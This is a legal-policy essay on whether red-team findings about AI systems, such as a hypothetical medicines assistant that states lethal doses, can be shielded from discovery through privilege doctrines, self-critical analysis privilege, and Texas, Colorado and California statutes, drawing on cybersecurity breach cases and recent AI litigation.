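*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, recommends that outside lawyers commission the red team or even do the testing themselves. The maker of the medicines assistant would hire a law firm, and the firm would hire testers under a letter stating that it needs their findings to advise on legal liability. Separate testers would work for the engineers. The lawyers' testers would tie each finding to a legal consequence, such as noting that six lethal answers in 200 conversations could support a claim for failure to warn. The law firm would show the report only to employees who needed it to deal with that legal risk, and keep a list of their names.

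Testers are not usually lawyers, so to claim privilege the developer would rely on United States v. Kovel, a 1961 appeals court ruling about an accountant who worked for a law firm. The court held that privilege can cover an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances, but not one whose own advice the client wants. A red team's report is useful to engineers even if nobody sues, so an opponent will argue that the developer wanted the testers' advice and hired a law firm to hide it.

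### What a judge will ask

Most federal courts ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., requires only that legal advice be one of the significant purposes. The US Supreme Court took a case about which test is right, heard argument in January 2023 and dismissed it two weeks later without deciding. California's state courts look at the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, which is more favorable to companies.

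Under any of these tests, the developer's claim is strongest if the red team checks compliance with a particular law, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring. It is weaker for general safety testing, which a careful company would do anyway. After hackers broke into its systems, for example, the health insurer Premera claimed privilege for technology audits from the two years before the breach. The judge found that the audits were normal business functions and that putting a lawyer in charge had not changed that.

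To decide whether a document is protected as work product, a judge asks whether the company would have produced much the same document without expecting a lawsuit. The expectation must also be reasonable. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, point out that a company can hardly expect litigation over security measures that have not yet failed. A developer that tests an assistant before release has the same difficulty. OpenAI would have a better claim for new tests about self-harm, because it already faces lawsuits over self-harm. But a company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve evidence, so a developer that says it expected one when it ordered a test can't easily deny expecting one when it deleted the logs.

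A court can also order disclosure of work product if the other side has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. A family whose expert has the weights could rerun the 200 conversations, which weakens its claim of need. But a rerun wouldn't show what the developer knew before release, so the family could still argue that it needs the material.

A company that shows a privileged report to almost any outsider waives lawyer-client privilege, sometimes for related documents too. Work-product protection usually survives unless the outsider is an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator must then give it to private plaintiffs. A company can't rely on the favourable parts of a privileged report and withhold the rest, so a developer that wants to show the jury a clean result from its lawyers' red team may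 have to hand over the bad results as well.

The facts in the report are not privileged, whatever the judge decides about the report itself. The family's lawyer can't ask a product manager what the report said, but can ask whether she knows of conversations in which the assistant stated a lethal dose. She has to answer truthfully even if she learned of them only from the report. Keeping circulation narrow, as advised, therefore also means that fewer employees will know these facts and have to disclose them, an effect left out of the advice.

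### Two investigations of one breach

Most precedents on experts hired by lawyers involve companies that were hacked. After hackers stole customers' payment card data from Target in 2013, the retailer ran two investigations. The card industry's rules required one, and Target accepted that plaintiffs could have the results. Target's lawyers supervised the other, which did not focus on repairing the breach. In 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota let the company withhold the documents from the lawyers' investigation. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same structure for AI, with one red team for the business and another for the lawyers.

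Capital One tried to get the same protection with a single investigation. In 2019, the day after it discovered that hackers had taken the data of 100 million customers, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate at the lawyers' direction. But Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for nearly identical services, and the bank at first paid it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, who passed it to the board and dozens of technical employees. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand the report over, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of litigation.

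Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, sued his law firm, Clark Hill, after hackers put his asylum application online. Clark Hill told the court that it had run two investigations, one by its usual security company, eSentire, for the business and one by a consultant for its outside lawyers. *Potential Solutions for Maintaining Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protections* (Peretti, Knight and Poole, 2021) explains why the judge did not believe this. eSentire had written a timeline of events but apparently no findings. Clark Hill had also said in its sworn answers that everything it understood about the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. The consultant's report contained pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. The judge concluded that Clark Hill's "true objective" was to get the consultant's expertise in cybersecurity.

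Under these rulings, if a developer's business red team does thorough work, plaintiffs can obtain its report, and privilege protects only what the lawyers' team found in addition. If the business team does very little, the lawyers' report becomes the company's only substantial account of the fault, and a judge may order the company to disclose it, as happened to Clark Hill. Running two investigations also costs roughly twice as much as running one. No one whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed recommended this as a way to protect privilege. One interviewee said that lawyers had misread the Target case, where the card industry would have required a separate investigation anyway.

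### Rulings on AI companies

Courts have applied these rules to several records that resemble red-team results. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang considered a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models. Employees and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance, according to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. Wang held that the spreadsheet was a business document. It had no privilege label and no comments from a lawyer, only two entries suggesting that someone contact a lawyer.

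The same order covered staff Slack messages about training and safety. OpenAI's general counsel had set up one channel for legal questions, and the company claimed privilege for everything in it. Wang judged the messages one at a time and protected only those that asked for legal advice or passed it on. In one exchange elsewhere on Slack, employees considered ignoring legal advice without saying what it was. A jury might well think worse of that exchange than of the advice itself, but the exchange was not privileged because it revealed no advice.

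Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson took a similar approach in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), in which authors accuse Meta of training its models on pirated books. He reviewed one document entry by entry and let Meta redact what its lawyers had written. But he ordered it to reveal the entries of an employee who had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", because the employee was only carrying out a compliance policy.

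The authors suing Meta also relied on the crime-fraud exception, arguing that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them. Hixson rejected this because the document was written after the downloading, and the exception covers only advice that furthers a crime or fraud still planned or under way. Lawyers who commission a red team before release can't use that timing argument. They would have to argue that selling a product with a known fault is not a crime or a fraud, which is often true. However, the judge who applied the exception to Meta's research on teenagers accepted a broader kind of misconduct.

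OpenAI's deletion of two training datasets in 2022 led to a dispute over whether it had waived privilege. The datasets contained books that an employee had downloaded in 2018 from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors suing it that the datasets were deleted because of "non-use", and later said that the reasons were privileged. In February 2026 Judge Stein set aside Magistrate Judge Wang's order finding that OpenAI had waived privilege. He held that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI could deny infringing copyright wilfully without waiving privilege. However, it can't offer testimony that its employees believed they were acting lawfully. That could be expensive, since damages for each work can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement but can fall to $200 if the infringer proves good faith. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* presents the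 decision as a roadmap for other defendants.

If courts extend this reasoning to injury cases, the maker of the medicines assistant could deny that it consciously disregarded the danger and still withhold its lawyers' red-team report. But it would risk losing the privilege if a vice-president testified that she believed the assistant was safe because the lawyers had tested it.

Prompts written by lawyers have received more protection than OpenAI's spreadsheet. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), authors supported their complaint with ChatGPT's summaries of their books, and OpenAI asked for every prompt they had tried. The court made them disclose the prompts and outputs behind the complaint but not the unsuccessful tests, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). The authors' lawyers had written the prompts, so disclosing them would reveal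 the lawyers' thinking about the case. A developer could make the same argument for tests that its own lawyers design once a lawsuit is likely. The family could also make it to withhold tests by its expert, who may run many conversations in which the assistant behaves perfectly.

Work product protection does not cover testing that an employee starts without direction from a lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports a 2026 ruling from New York that material a client produces without such direction is not work product, whether or not the client used an AI tool.

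The closest ruling on whether red teaming is privileged came on May 29, 2026, in a case against Workday, which sells software that helps employers choose among job applicants. The plaintiffs say the software is more likely to reject people who are Black, disabled or over 40, and they wanted the data from Workday's own bias tests. They argued that code written by data scientists is engineering, not a communication with a lawyer. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday. The company had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, not business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had also published an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not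 waive privilege.

She did order Workday to produce the reports it prepares on its own workforce under federal employment rules. Workday uses the same tools as its customers, so those reports could show what it knew about differences between groups.

No court appears to have decided whether privilege covers a red team looking for dangerous behaviour in a chat assistant. Eichen and colleagues wrote that no court had ruled on red teaming at all. The Workday decision only partly fills that gap, because it is one magistrate judge's order and whether a hiring tool is biased is a legal question under discrimination law. Testing a chat assistant for lethal doses is more like a crash test. A judge who followed Beeler might protect the test if lawyers really had designed it to assess liability, but one who followed the Capital One ruling would probably ask whether the developer would have run it anyway.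 If the product answers questions about medicines, it is hard to see how the developer could deny that it would have.

### What lawyers did to the reports

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how this uncertainty affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022, they held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers who manage the response to hacking, the technical investigators those lawyers hire, insurers and regulators. The sample included lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators from 65% of the security firms with similar ties, but no in-house company lawyers. Because recording made people uncomfortable, the researchers took notes and later sent everyone a summary to check. Interviews like these can show how a practice works, but not how common it is.

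All 23 lawyers who manage breaches said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases had a report before the Capital One ruling and fewer than 25% did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the client's security had been good, so the companies with the most to learn were the least likely to get one.

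When investigators wrote a report, the lawyers edited it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator had spent two or three days arguing over whether the report could call a server vulnerable. Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, because if a client received nine, followed three and was hacked again, the next plaintiff would have a list of the six it had not followed.

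Some lawyers thought it was enough to give recommendations orally or summarise them in their own memo. The investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block, and that the person who hears the advice may leave the company before carrying it out. Others compared advice passed on by lawyers to a game of telephone. IT managers also lost a document they could have used to ask for a bigger budget.

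The rules affected the investigations as well as the reports. Some lawyers hired a security firm that had never worked for the client, because a court would be less likely to see its work as ordinary business. The firm then had to learn the network while looking for the intruder. Lawyers sometimes asked the employees who knew the systems best to leave a call once they had answered a question. Investigators were reluctant to suggest tests the lawyers had not requested, because they now get much of their work from a few law firms.

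Insurers almost never saw a written report, which made it harder for them to learn which precautions work. Some lawyers showed them slides but would not let them make copies or take photographs. One state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted by threatening a company's licence, but another official had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies no longer wrote them.

Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that the secrecy was worthwhile even for the companies. Few breaches lead to a lawsuit, few of those lawsuits reach discovery, and judges often reject privilege claims. They suspect that some law firms stress the danger partly so they can keep leading every investigation.

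They propose a new privilege that would begin with the breach, whether or not a lawyer took part. It would cover communications among a company's own technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers, auditors and regulators without waiving the privilege. They also suggest a rule of evidence, modelled on the one for repairs made after an injury, to stop plaintiffs from using the response to a breach as proof of fault. To keep companies accountable, they would either require a standard report after every serious incident or have independent providers or automated tools collect the logs and files that plaintiffs need. Unlike earlier proposals for a cybersecurity privilege, theirs would not cover tests done before a breach.

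For the medicines assistant, this would protect the engineers' investigation after a user's death. A required process would preserve the conversation and the exact version of the model for the family, and the tester's report from three weeks before release would still be open to discovery.

### Who stops hearing about the fault

An AI developer that follows the advice on privilege will face the same pressures. Privilege allows the lawyers to tell the engineers about the six lethal conversations, and Eichen and colleagues would allow access for employees who are fixing the legal risk. But every extra reader weakens the claim of privilege, and in the Capital One case the court counted it against the bank that dozens of technical employees had read the report. Engineers also need the exact prompts, the part of a report that a lawyer would least want to circulate. Someone working on a related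 product might find the prompts just as useful but never learn that they exist.

Protecting privilege also gives developers a reason to withhold test results from outsiders. Eichen and colleagues write that the safest course is to disclose nothing based on the red teaming, or as little as possible, to regulators or the public. Beeler counted it in Workday's favour that the company had not given its data to a regulator. An outside auditor might notice that other companies have the same fault, but a developer that shows the auditor its results takes a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

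The worked example left this cost out. It assumed that a developer with a privileged report always makes the cheap repair. Suppose instead that the engineers learn enough to make it in only a share f of cases. In millions of dollars, the two totals become:

Developer's cost with a privileged test: 7 − 2f

Society's cost: 21 − 9f

If f is 1, the developer's cost is 5 and society's is 12, as in the original example. If f is 0.8, these costs rise to 5.4 and 13.8. The developer still tests, because not testing would cost it 6, and society still bears less than the 20 it would bear if nobody tested. If f falls below one half, the developer has no reason to test.

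### Would developers test less without privilege?

The case for privilege is that without it, some of these tests would never happen, and a report that only five people read is better than none. Eichen and colleagues argue that proper red teaming creates a considerable paper trail, which companies have a reason to avoid. The arithmetic supports privilege for a developer that would otherwise skip the test. But a developer that would test anyway makes both kinds of repair under ordinary discovery, which brings society's cost down to 8. Privilege raises that cost to 12 because the developer can then leave the expensive defect unrepaired.

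Whether privilege helps therefore depends on how many developers would test without it. Let t be their share, and suppose they are otherwise like the rest. Without privilege, society's average cost is 8t + 20(1 − t), or 20 − 12t. Privilege is an improvement only if this exceeds 12, the average cost with privilege, so t must be below two-thirds. If a fifth of the cheap repairs are missed because the findings don't reach the engineers, t must be below about 52%.

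Nobody has measured t for AI, but the interviews offer some evidence from cybersecurity. Companies can rarely claim privilege for security tests done before a breach, yet almost everyone Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this had little effect on whether companies ran the tests. The lawyers' agreement is especially persuasive because they would gain from saying the opposite. Some still worried that clients would be less frank or test less. Several also admitted to softening the results. One received an assessment full of red warnings and told the testers to leave it as a draft.

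This evidence probably overstates how willing AI developers are to test. A company that skips a security test may be hacked and lose its own data and several weeks of business, whereas if a chat assistant harms a user, most of the loss falls on the user. Developers may still be likely to test for misuse without privilege, in which case privilege would mainly hide results that plaintiffs could otherwise have obtained. They are probably least likely to test without privilege for slow harms such as loneliness, so the argument for protection is strongest there. But a study of whether users feel lonelier has no obvious legal purpose, so a court is less likely to treat it as privileged than a test for bias in hiring.

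A developer can reduce the conflict by letting engineers test and write reports as usual, and asking lawyers for separate advice on what the results mean for its liability. The judge in the Premera case said a document an attorney drafts from such records to prepare for litigation would be protected. The engineers would then have the prompts, the transcripts and the failure rate, and the lawyers could be frank about the likely damages. The family could still obtain the engineers' report, so this approach does not help a developer that would rather skip testing than risk disclosure.

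## Protection for self-critical analysis and credit for self-reporting

Some American judges have used the self-critical analysis privilege to protect an organisation's frank review of its own failings, even when no lawyer took part. The privilege would suit a developer whose engineers test and write reports as usual, but few courts still apply it. Legislatures have passed narrower protections for hospitals, lenders and road agencies. Some regulators allow the evidence to be used but reduce the penalty for a firm that reports and corrects its own violations.

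### From Bredice to Dowling

After a patient died at Doctors Hospital in Washington, D.C., the estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of staff meetings that had reviewed the death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused the request. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if a malpractice lawyer could read the criticism to a jury, and that future patients would suffer. The estate could get the minutes only by showing exceptional circumstances.

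A year later, a federal judge in Georgia applied the idea to a discrimination suit against the aircraft maker Lockheed, which had assigned a team to study its own record on equal employment. He gave the plaintiffs access to the underlying facts and statistics but not to the team's opinions and conclusions. Over the next two decades, some trial judges adopted the privilege and others rejected it.

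The US Supreme Court made this protection harder to defend in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Rosalie Tung, a business school professor, complained that the university had denied her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, demanded the confidential reviews of her work and the files of five male colleagues. The university argued that reviewers would be less frank if outsiders could read what they wrote. The Court ruled unanimously for the agency. It reasoned that Congress had applied the discrimination law to universities without protecting such files, and that any proof of discrimination would most likely be in them. The Court accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others might support their judgments with specific examples. Engineers who expect a jury to read their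 test reports might also give specific evidence for their conclusions.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a case closer to product testing, an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court in California held that even if the privilege existed, it did not cover routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. The court said companies have many other reasons to hold such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

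The privilege has survived in some courts. In 1994 a federal judge in Florida applied it to a chemical company's pollution studies because they examined what had already happened. But California's state courts cannot create privileges that the legislature has not enacted, and a California appeals court rejected this privilege in 1996. A federal court hearing a claim under California law would also apply California's privilege rules. If the medicines assistant killed a user in San Francisco, the developer would therefore have almost no chance of using the privilege against the family.

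### The four parts applied to a safety test

The test in *Dowling* has four parts. The document must come from a critical self-analysis by the party seeking protection. The public must have a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information. Discovery must threaten to reduce that flow. Finally, the party must have prepared the document expecting to keep it confidential, and must have done so.

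A court that accepts the privilege would probably find that the tester's report on the medicines assistant meets the first part of the test, since the developer was examining its own product for faults. The six transcripts fit less well than the tester's guess at the cause, because they record what the assistant did and contain no criticism. The report easily meets the second part, because the public benefits if developers find out which conversations lead to lethal advice.

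On the third part, the developer has to persuade the judge that it would test less if plaintiffs could see the results. This may be awkward to argue, because it implies that without protection the developer would sell a medicines product without checking it. The argument has some basis, since the developer in the worked example saved money by not testing, but the *Dowling* court rejected much the same argument about ships. A company that studies whether its users become lonelier would have a better case. It could point to Meta, where lawyers tried to block research on teenagers because of the litigation risk.

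AI developers have made the fourth part, confidentiality, difficult to meet because many publish summaries of their safety tests when they release a model, and some give government institutes or outside testers access before release. If the developer of the assistant had published the failure rate, it could hardly claim that the rate was confidential. It might still protect an unpublished discussion of the cause, but losing the privilege for results it publishes would discourage it from publishing the next one.

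Even a judge who found all four parts satisfied could follow the Lockheed decision and order the developer to hand over the transcripts and the failure rate. *Bredice* concerned an investigation after a death, and the privilege fits that kind of investigation much better than it fits the test that might have prevented a user's death.

### What legislatures protected instead

Congress has been more willing than the courts to protect particular kinds of self-examination, but the conditions vary a good deal.

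| Protection | What it shields | From whom | On what condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Error reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | Courts, regulators and people who sue, with narrow exceptions | The hospital must prepare the material for such an organisation and report it there |
| Lenders' self-tests (1996) | Results of tests for discrimination | Regulators and loan applicants who allege discrimination | The lender must correct any likely violation |
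| Road-hazard data | Reports and data gathered to choose dangerous sites for federal safety money | People suing over an accident at the site | The agency must have gathered the data for that purpose |
| Aviation safety reports | Reports of mistakes by pilots and other staff | Mainly the regulator's penalties and requests for public records | The mistake must be inadvertent and the report prompt |

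A patient safety organisation collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the patient's lawyer can get the medical chart, which records the dose, but not an analysis of why two vials looked alike that the hospital prepared for the organisation. The act does not require the hospital to change the vials. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that the act shielded a pharmacy chain's error reports from the state regulator. Florida's supreme court read it more narrowly in 2017, holding that it does not protect incident reports that state law requires.

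The rule for lenders comes closest to protecting a red team. A bank might send Black and white testers with identical finances to ask about a mortgage, then compare how its staff treat them. The rule protects only self-tests, meaning tests that create new information, so a statistical study of existing loan files doesn't qualify. By the same definition, the 200 conversations with the medicines assistant would count as a self-test, but a search through real users' conversations would not. A lender loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence.

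In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court considered the road-hazard law. A woman had died in a crash at an intersection in Washington State three weeks before the county won federal money to improve it, on its second request. Her husband sued and sought the intersection's accident history. The Court unanimously upheld the law and held that it protects information a county gathers to apply for the money, but not accident reports that a sheriff wrote for other purposes and still holds. The husband could therefore use the sheriff's files to prove the earlier crashes, but could not use the county's assessment of the danger. The law gives this protection without requiring the county to improve the road.

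Aviation reports have weaker protection in lawsuits. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of mistakes since 1976. A pilot who reports within ten days can avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the mistake was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. Airlines run similar programmes with the regulator, but judges disagree about whether crash victims can get those reports. One judge protected American Airlines' reports after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but another refused to protect an airline's reports after a 2006 crash in Kentucky.

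### Less punishment for firms that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, but its policy doesn't keep the evidence secret. A company that discovers a violation through its own systematic checks must normally tell the EPA within 21 days and correct the problem within 60. If it meets all nine of the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets 75% off that part. Either company may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by delaying the installation of a filter and would normally pay another $400,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it meets every condition, it pays only the $100,000.

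The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and it does not stop a neighbour from suing over the pollution. An AI policy on the same terms would give the medicines assistant's maker credit for reporting the six transcripts before anyone died, but would not protect it from the family's lawsuit afterwards.

Many states went further. In 1993, Oregon made companies' environmental audit reports privileged, and more than twenty states eventually adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. Texas's 1995 law protects audit reports in civil and administrative cases, but a company loses the protection if it does not promptly make appropriate efforts to correct what it found. The EPA opposed these privileges because they could hide evidence of serious violations and keep the public from learning of them.

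### Whether protection led to more testing

The research gives more support to penalty relief than to secrecy, and it gives neither very strong support.

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturing plants in states with and without audit laws and found no significant difference in how much they audited or disclosed. A 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse suggests a likely reason. More than 90% of the companies that audited said they did so partly to find violations before an inspector did. The prospect of inspection seems to have given companies enough incentive to audit without the laws. The *Dowling* court also thought that ship owners already had enough incentive.

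In a 1999 article, the health lawyer Susan Scheutzow similarly found no sign that hospitals filed more reports of disciplined doctors with a national database in states with stronger protection for doctors' reviews of each other. These reports are an indirect measure of review, since a hospital can review its doctors carefully and discipline none of them.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In a 2004 article, Pfaff and Sanchirico, whose theory of self-auditing had predicted that firms would investigate themselves too little, compared the disclosed violations with those that EPA inspectors found. They reported that the disclosed ones were typically minor, more often about missing paperwork and less often about emissions. The policy might have encouraged firms to disclose violations they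 could admit with little harm to themselves. Firms may also have repaired larger problems without telling anybody.

In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities used the policy to disclose violations more often if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if their state gave immunity for self-disclosed violations. In 2011 they found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to comply better and pollute less, while regulators inspected them less often. Neither study assigned the policy at random, so part of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that comes forward. Mary Evans and colleagues, also in 2011, found no significant long-term effect of auditing on Michigan manufacturers' compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

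Reporting rose most sharply in Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law letting controllers report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment, except for gross negligence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the national air traffic service, wrote that the service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. No other change in the law is likely to explain an increase that large. But these are counts of reports, not accidents. The law also protected individual controllers who feared for their jobs, and a company that fears a jury has different reasons for keeping quiet.

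The American hospital act has no comparable before-and-after study. In 2019, fourteen years after the act passed, the federal health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said that the organisation's feedback had helped prevent future errors. This is encouraging, but hospitals that found the feedback useless would have been more likely to leave their organisation and so not be counted.

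The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Still, admitting faults did not produce the large increase in claims that a defence lawyer might have predicted.

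AI developers face far fewer inspections than chemical plants do. If penalty relief is attractive because companies fear inspection, a similar policy for AI might attract few reports until regulators can find violations on their own.

### Texas and Colorado

Texas has gone furthest in rewarding AI developers that look for faults. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant may not be found liable if it discovers a violation through feedback, through red-team testing or by following state agency guidelines. The protection also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

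The clause on discovery does not mention fixing the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a law firm's summary, describes the clause as a protection for "self-discovery". Read literally, the clause would let a developer find a violation, do nothing and escape the fine. A court might resist that reading, because a separate section gives every company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general complains, and requires proof of the cure.

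The protection matters less than it appears to, because the Texas law mostly forbids intentional conduct. For example, a company may not develop a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. A red team could discover that an assistant encourages self-harm, but would probably not discover that its employer intended this.

The Texas law also does not shield the records from disclosure. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's performance measures and any known limitations. Private parties cannot sue under the law, and its protection applies only to the state's action for penalties, so a family suing over a death caused by the medicines assistant could still ask for the tester's report.

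Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The version in Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Statutes* (2024) gave a defence to a developer that "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of red teaming or of feedback it had encouraged, so the developer had to fix the violation as well as find it. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a developer that complied with its duties was also presumed to have used reasonable care.

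Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. A comparison by the FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, shows that the new version removed both the presumption and the defences. It also dropped the duty of care and the requirement to assess a system's impact every year, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies' main duties are now to give people notice, let them correct wrong data and offer human review of adverse decisions. The firm considers the loss of the defences less important than it looks, because these duties are clearer. But developers now have less reason under the AI law to test for discrimination.

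In place of the defences, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general sends notice, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The company gets this chance whether or not it ever looked for problems. The attorney general may refuse it if the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure provision expires in 2030.

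The exception for knowing violations could bring back the incentive not to audit, which the 2024 defence was meant to remove. Suppose two lenders use the same software, which fails to send a required notice to one rejected applicant in 50. One lender audits itself, records the failure and takes four months to repair it. The other never checks. If the attorney general contacts both during those four months, the second lender gets 60 days to fix the failure, while the first may face penalties at once because its audit proves it knew.

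In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to apply the terms "knowing" and "repeated" only to systemic or uncorrected violations. The Chamber represents businesses that would benefit, but the request makes sense for testing. The first lender would be safer if the rules gave it credit for a repair already under way.

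The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it is unclear when Colorado will enforce it. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on an injunction that the developer xAI plans to request. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the suspension was still in place. In any case, the law does not change product liability, and complying with it is no defence to other claims, so Colorado's cure period would not help the maker of the medicines assistant against a bereaved family.

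### Protection through an outside auditor

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given the developers of certified models some protection in private lawsuits. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had used reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the bill in stronger terms, as civil immunity for harms caused by certified models.

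The presumption would have left the tester's report open to discovery but made it much more important, because the family would need it to show that the developer knew something the certifier did not. A family that could not afford extensive discovery would probably lose because of the certificate.

The legislature removed the presumption before passing the bill. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in September 2026, together with a law creating a register of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for choosing expert organisations to assess AI. BSA, a software trade association that opposed the bill, noted that it does not require developers to be audited. Under the July version of the bill, failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself have made a developer liable, according to the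 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). California therefore encourages outside assessment but gives developers little legal credit for it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a safe harbour for the auditor instead of the developer. They worry that a small auditing firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because it could face a ruinous lawsuit if an unfavourable report lowered a developer's share price. Independent researchers also fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or sue them for testing its safeguards.

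The proposed protection covers good-faith testing under rules disclosed in advance. The tester must report problems responsibly, must not misuse sensitive information and may have to prove afterwards that it met the conditions. Brundage and colleagues do not want blanket immunity, and they warn against a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm. A developer could offer much of this protection immediately by promising in its terms of service not to retaliate.

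However, the proposal would create more evidence and shield none of it. Auditors would see non-public material, including training processes and staff interviews, and recommend fixes. The board and relevant executives would get the full report, while the public would get a summary. Giving the board and executives the full report is sensible for safety because they can delay a release, but it would also give a plaintiff in California the proof about senior managers that punitive damages require. A developer that follows the recommendations has little to fear, but one that doubts it will follow them has a reason to avoid the audit.

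### The Sedona Conference's model

The most detailed proposal to protect a company's own records comes from cybersecurity. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2020), written by a working group of a legal research institute, calls for a new privilege for security information that would apply whether or not lawyers were involved. The privilege would be qualified, so a court could override it. A company could share the information with law enforcement without losing protection in later lawsuits.

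The privilege in the draft that Sedona released for comment would have protected only opinions, conclusions, assessments and similar judgments, according to Law360's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019). An opponent could still get them by showing a substantial need for them and no other way to obtain them. The company claiming the privilege would also have to prove that there was a cybersecurity threat.

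The Law360 article, by the law firm Troutman Pepper, predicted arguments about each of these limits. A company might label all its routine monitoring a response to a threat, and its opponents would say there was no particular threat. Lawyers would dispute whether a sentence was an opinion or a fact. A company might also show its analysis to an agency, then tell a jury that the agency had taken no action, while the plaintiff could not see the analysis. The firm thought any reform should cover safety and compliance generally, not just security.

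These disputes would be harder to settle for AI. A transcript of the medicines assistant recommending a lethal dose is a fact, and a tester's theory about the cause is an opinion. But developers often use a second model to judge whether an answer is dangerous. If that model marks six of 200 conversations as recommending a lethal dose, the failure rate depends on a judgment that no person made. A written description of a model's internal activity is even harder to classify, and the family would dispute the developer's claim that it is an interpretation rather than a measurement.

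### What victims would lose

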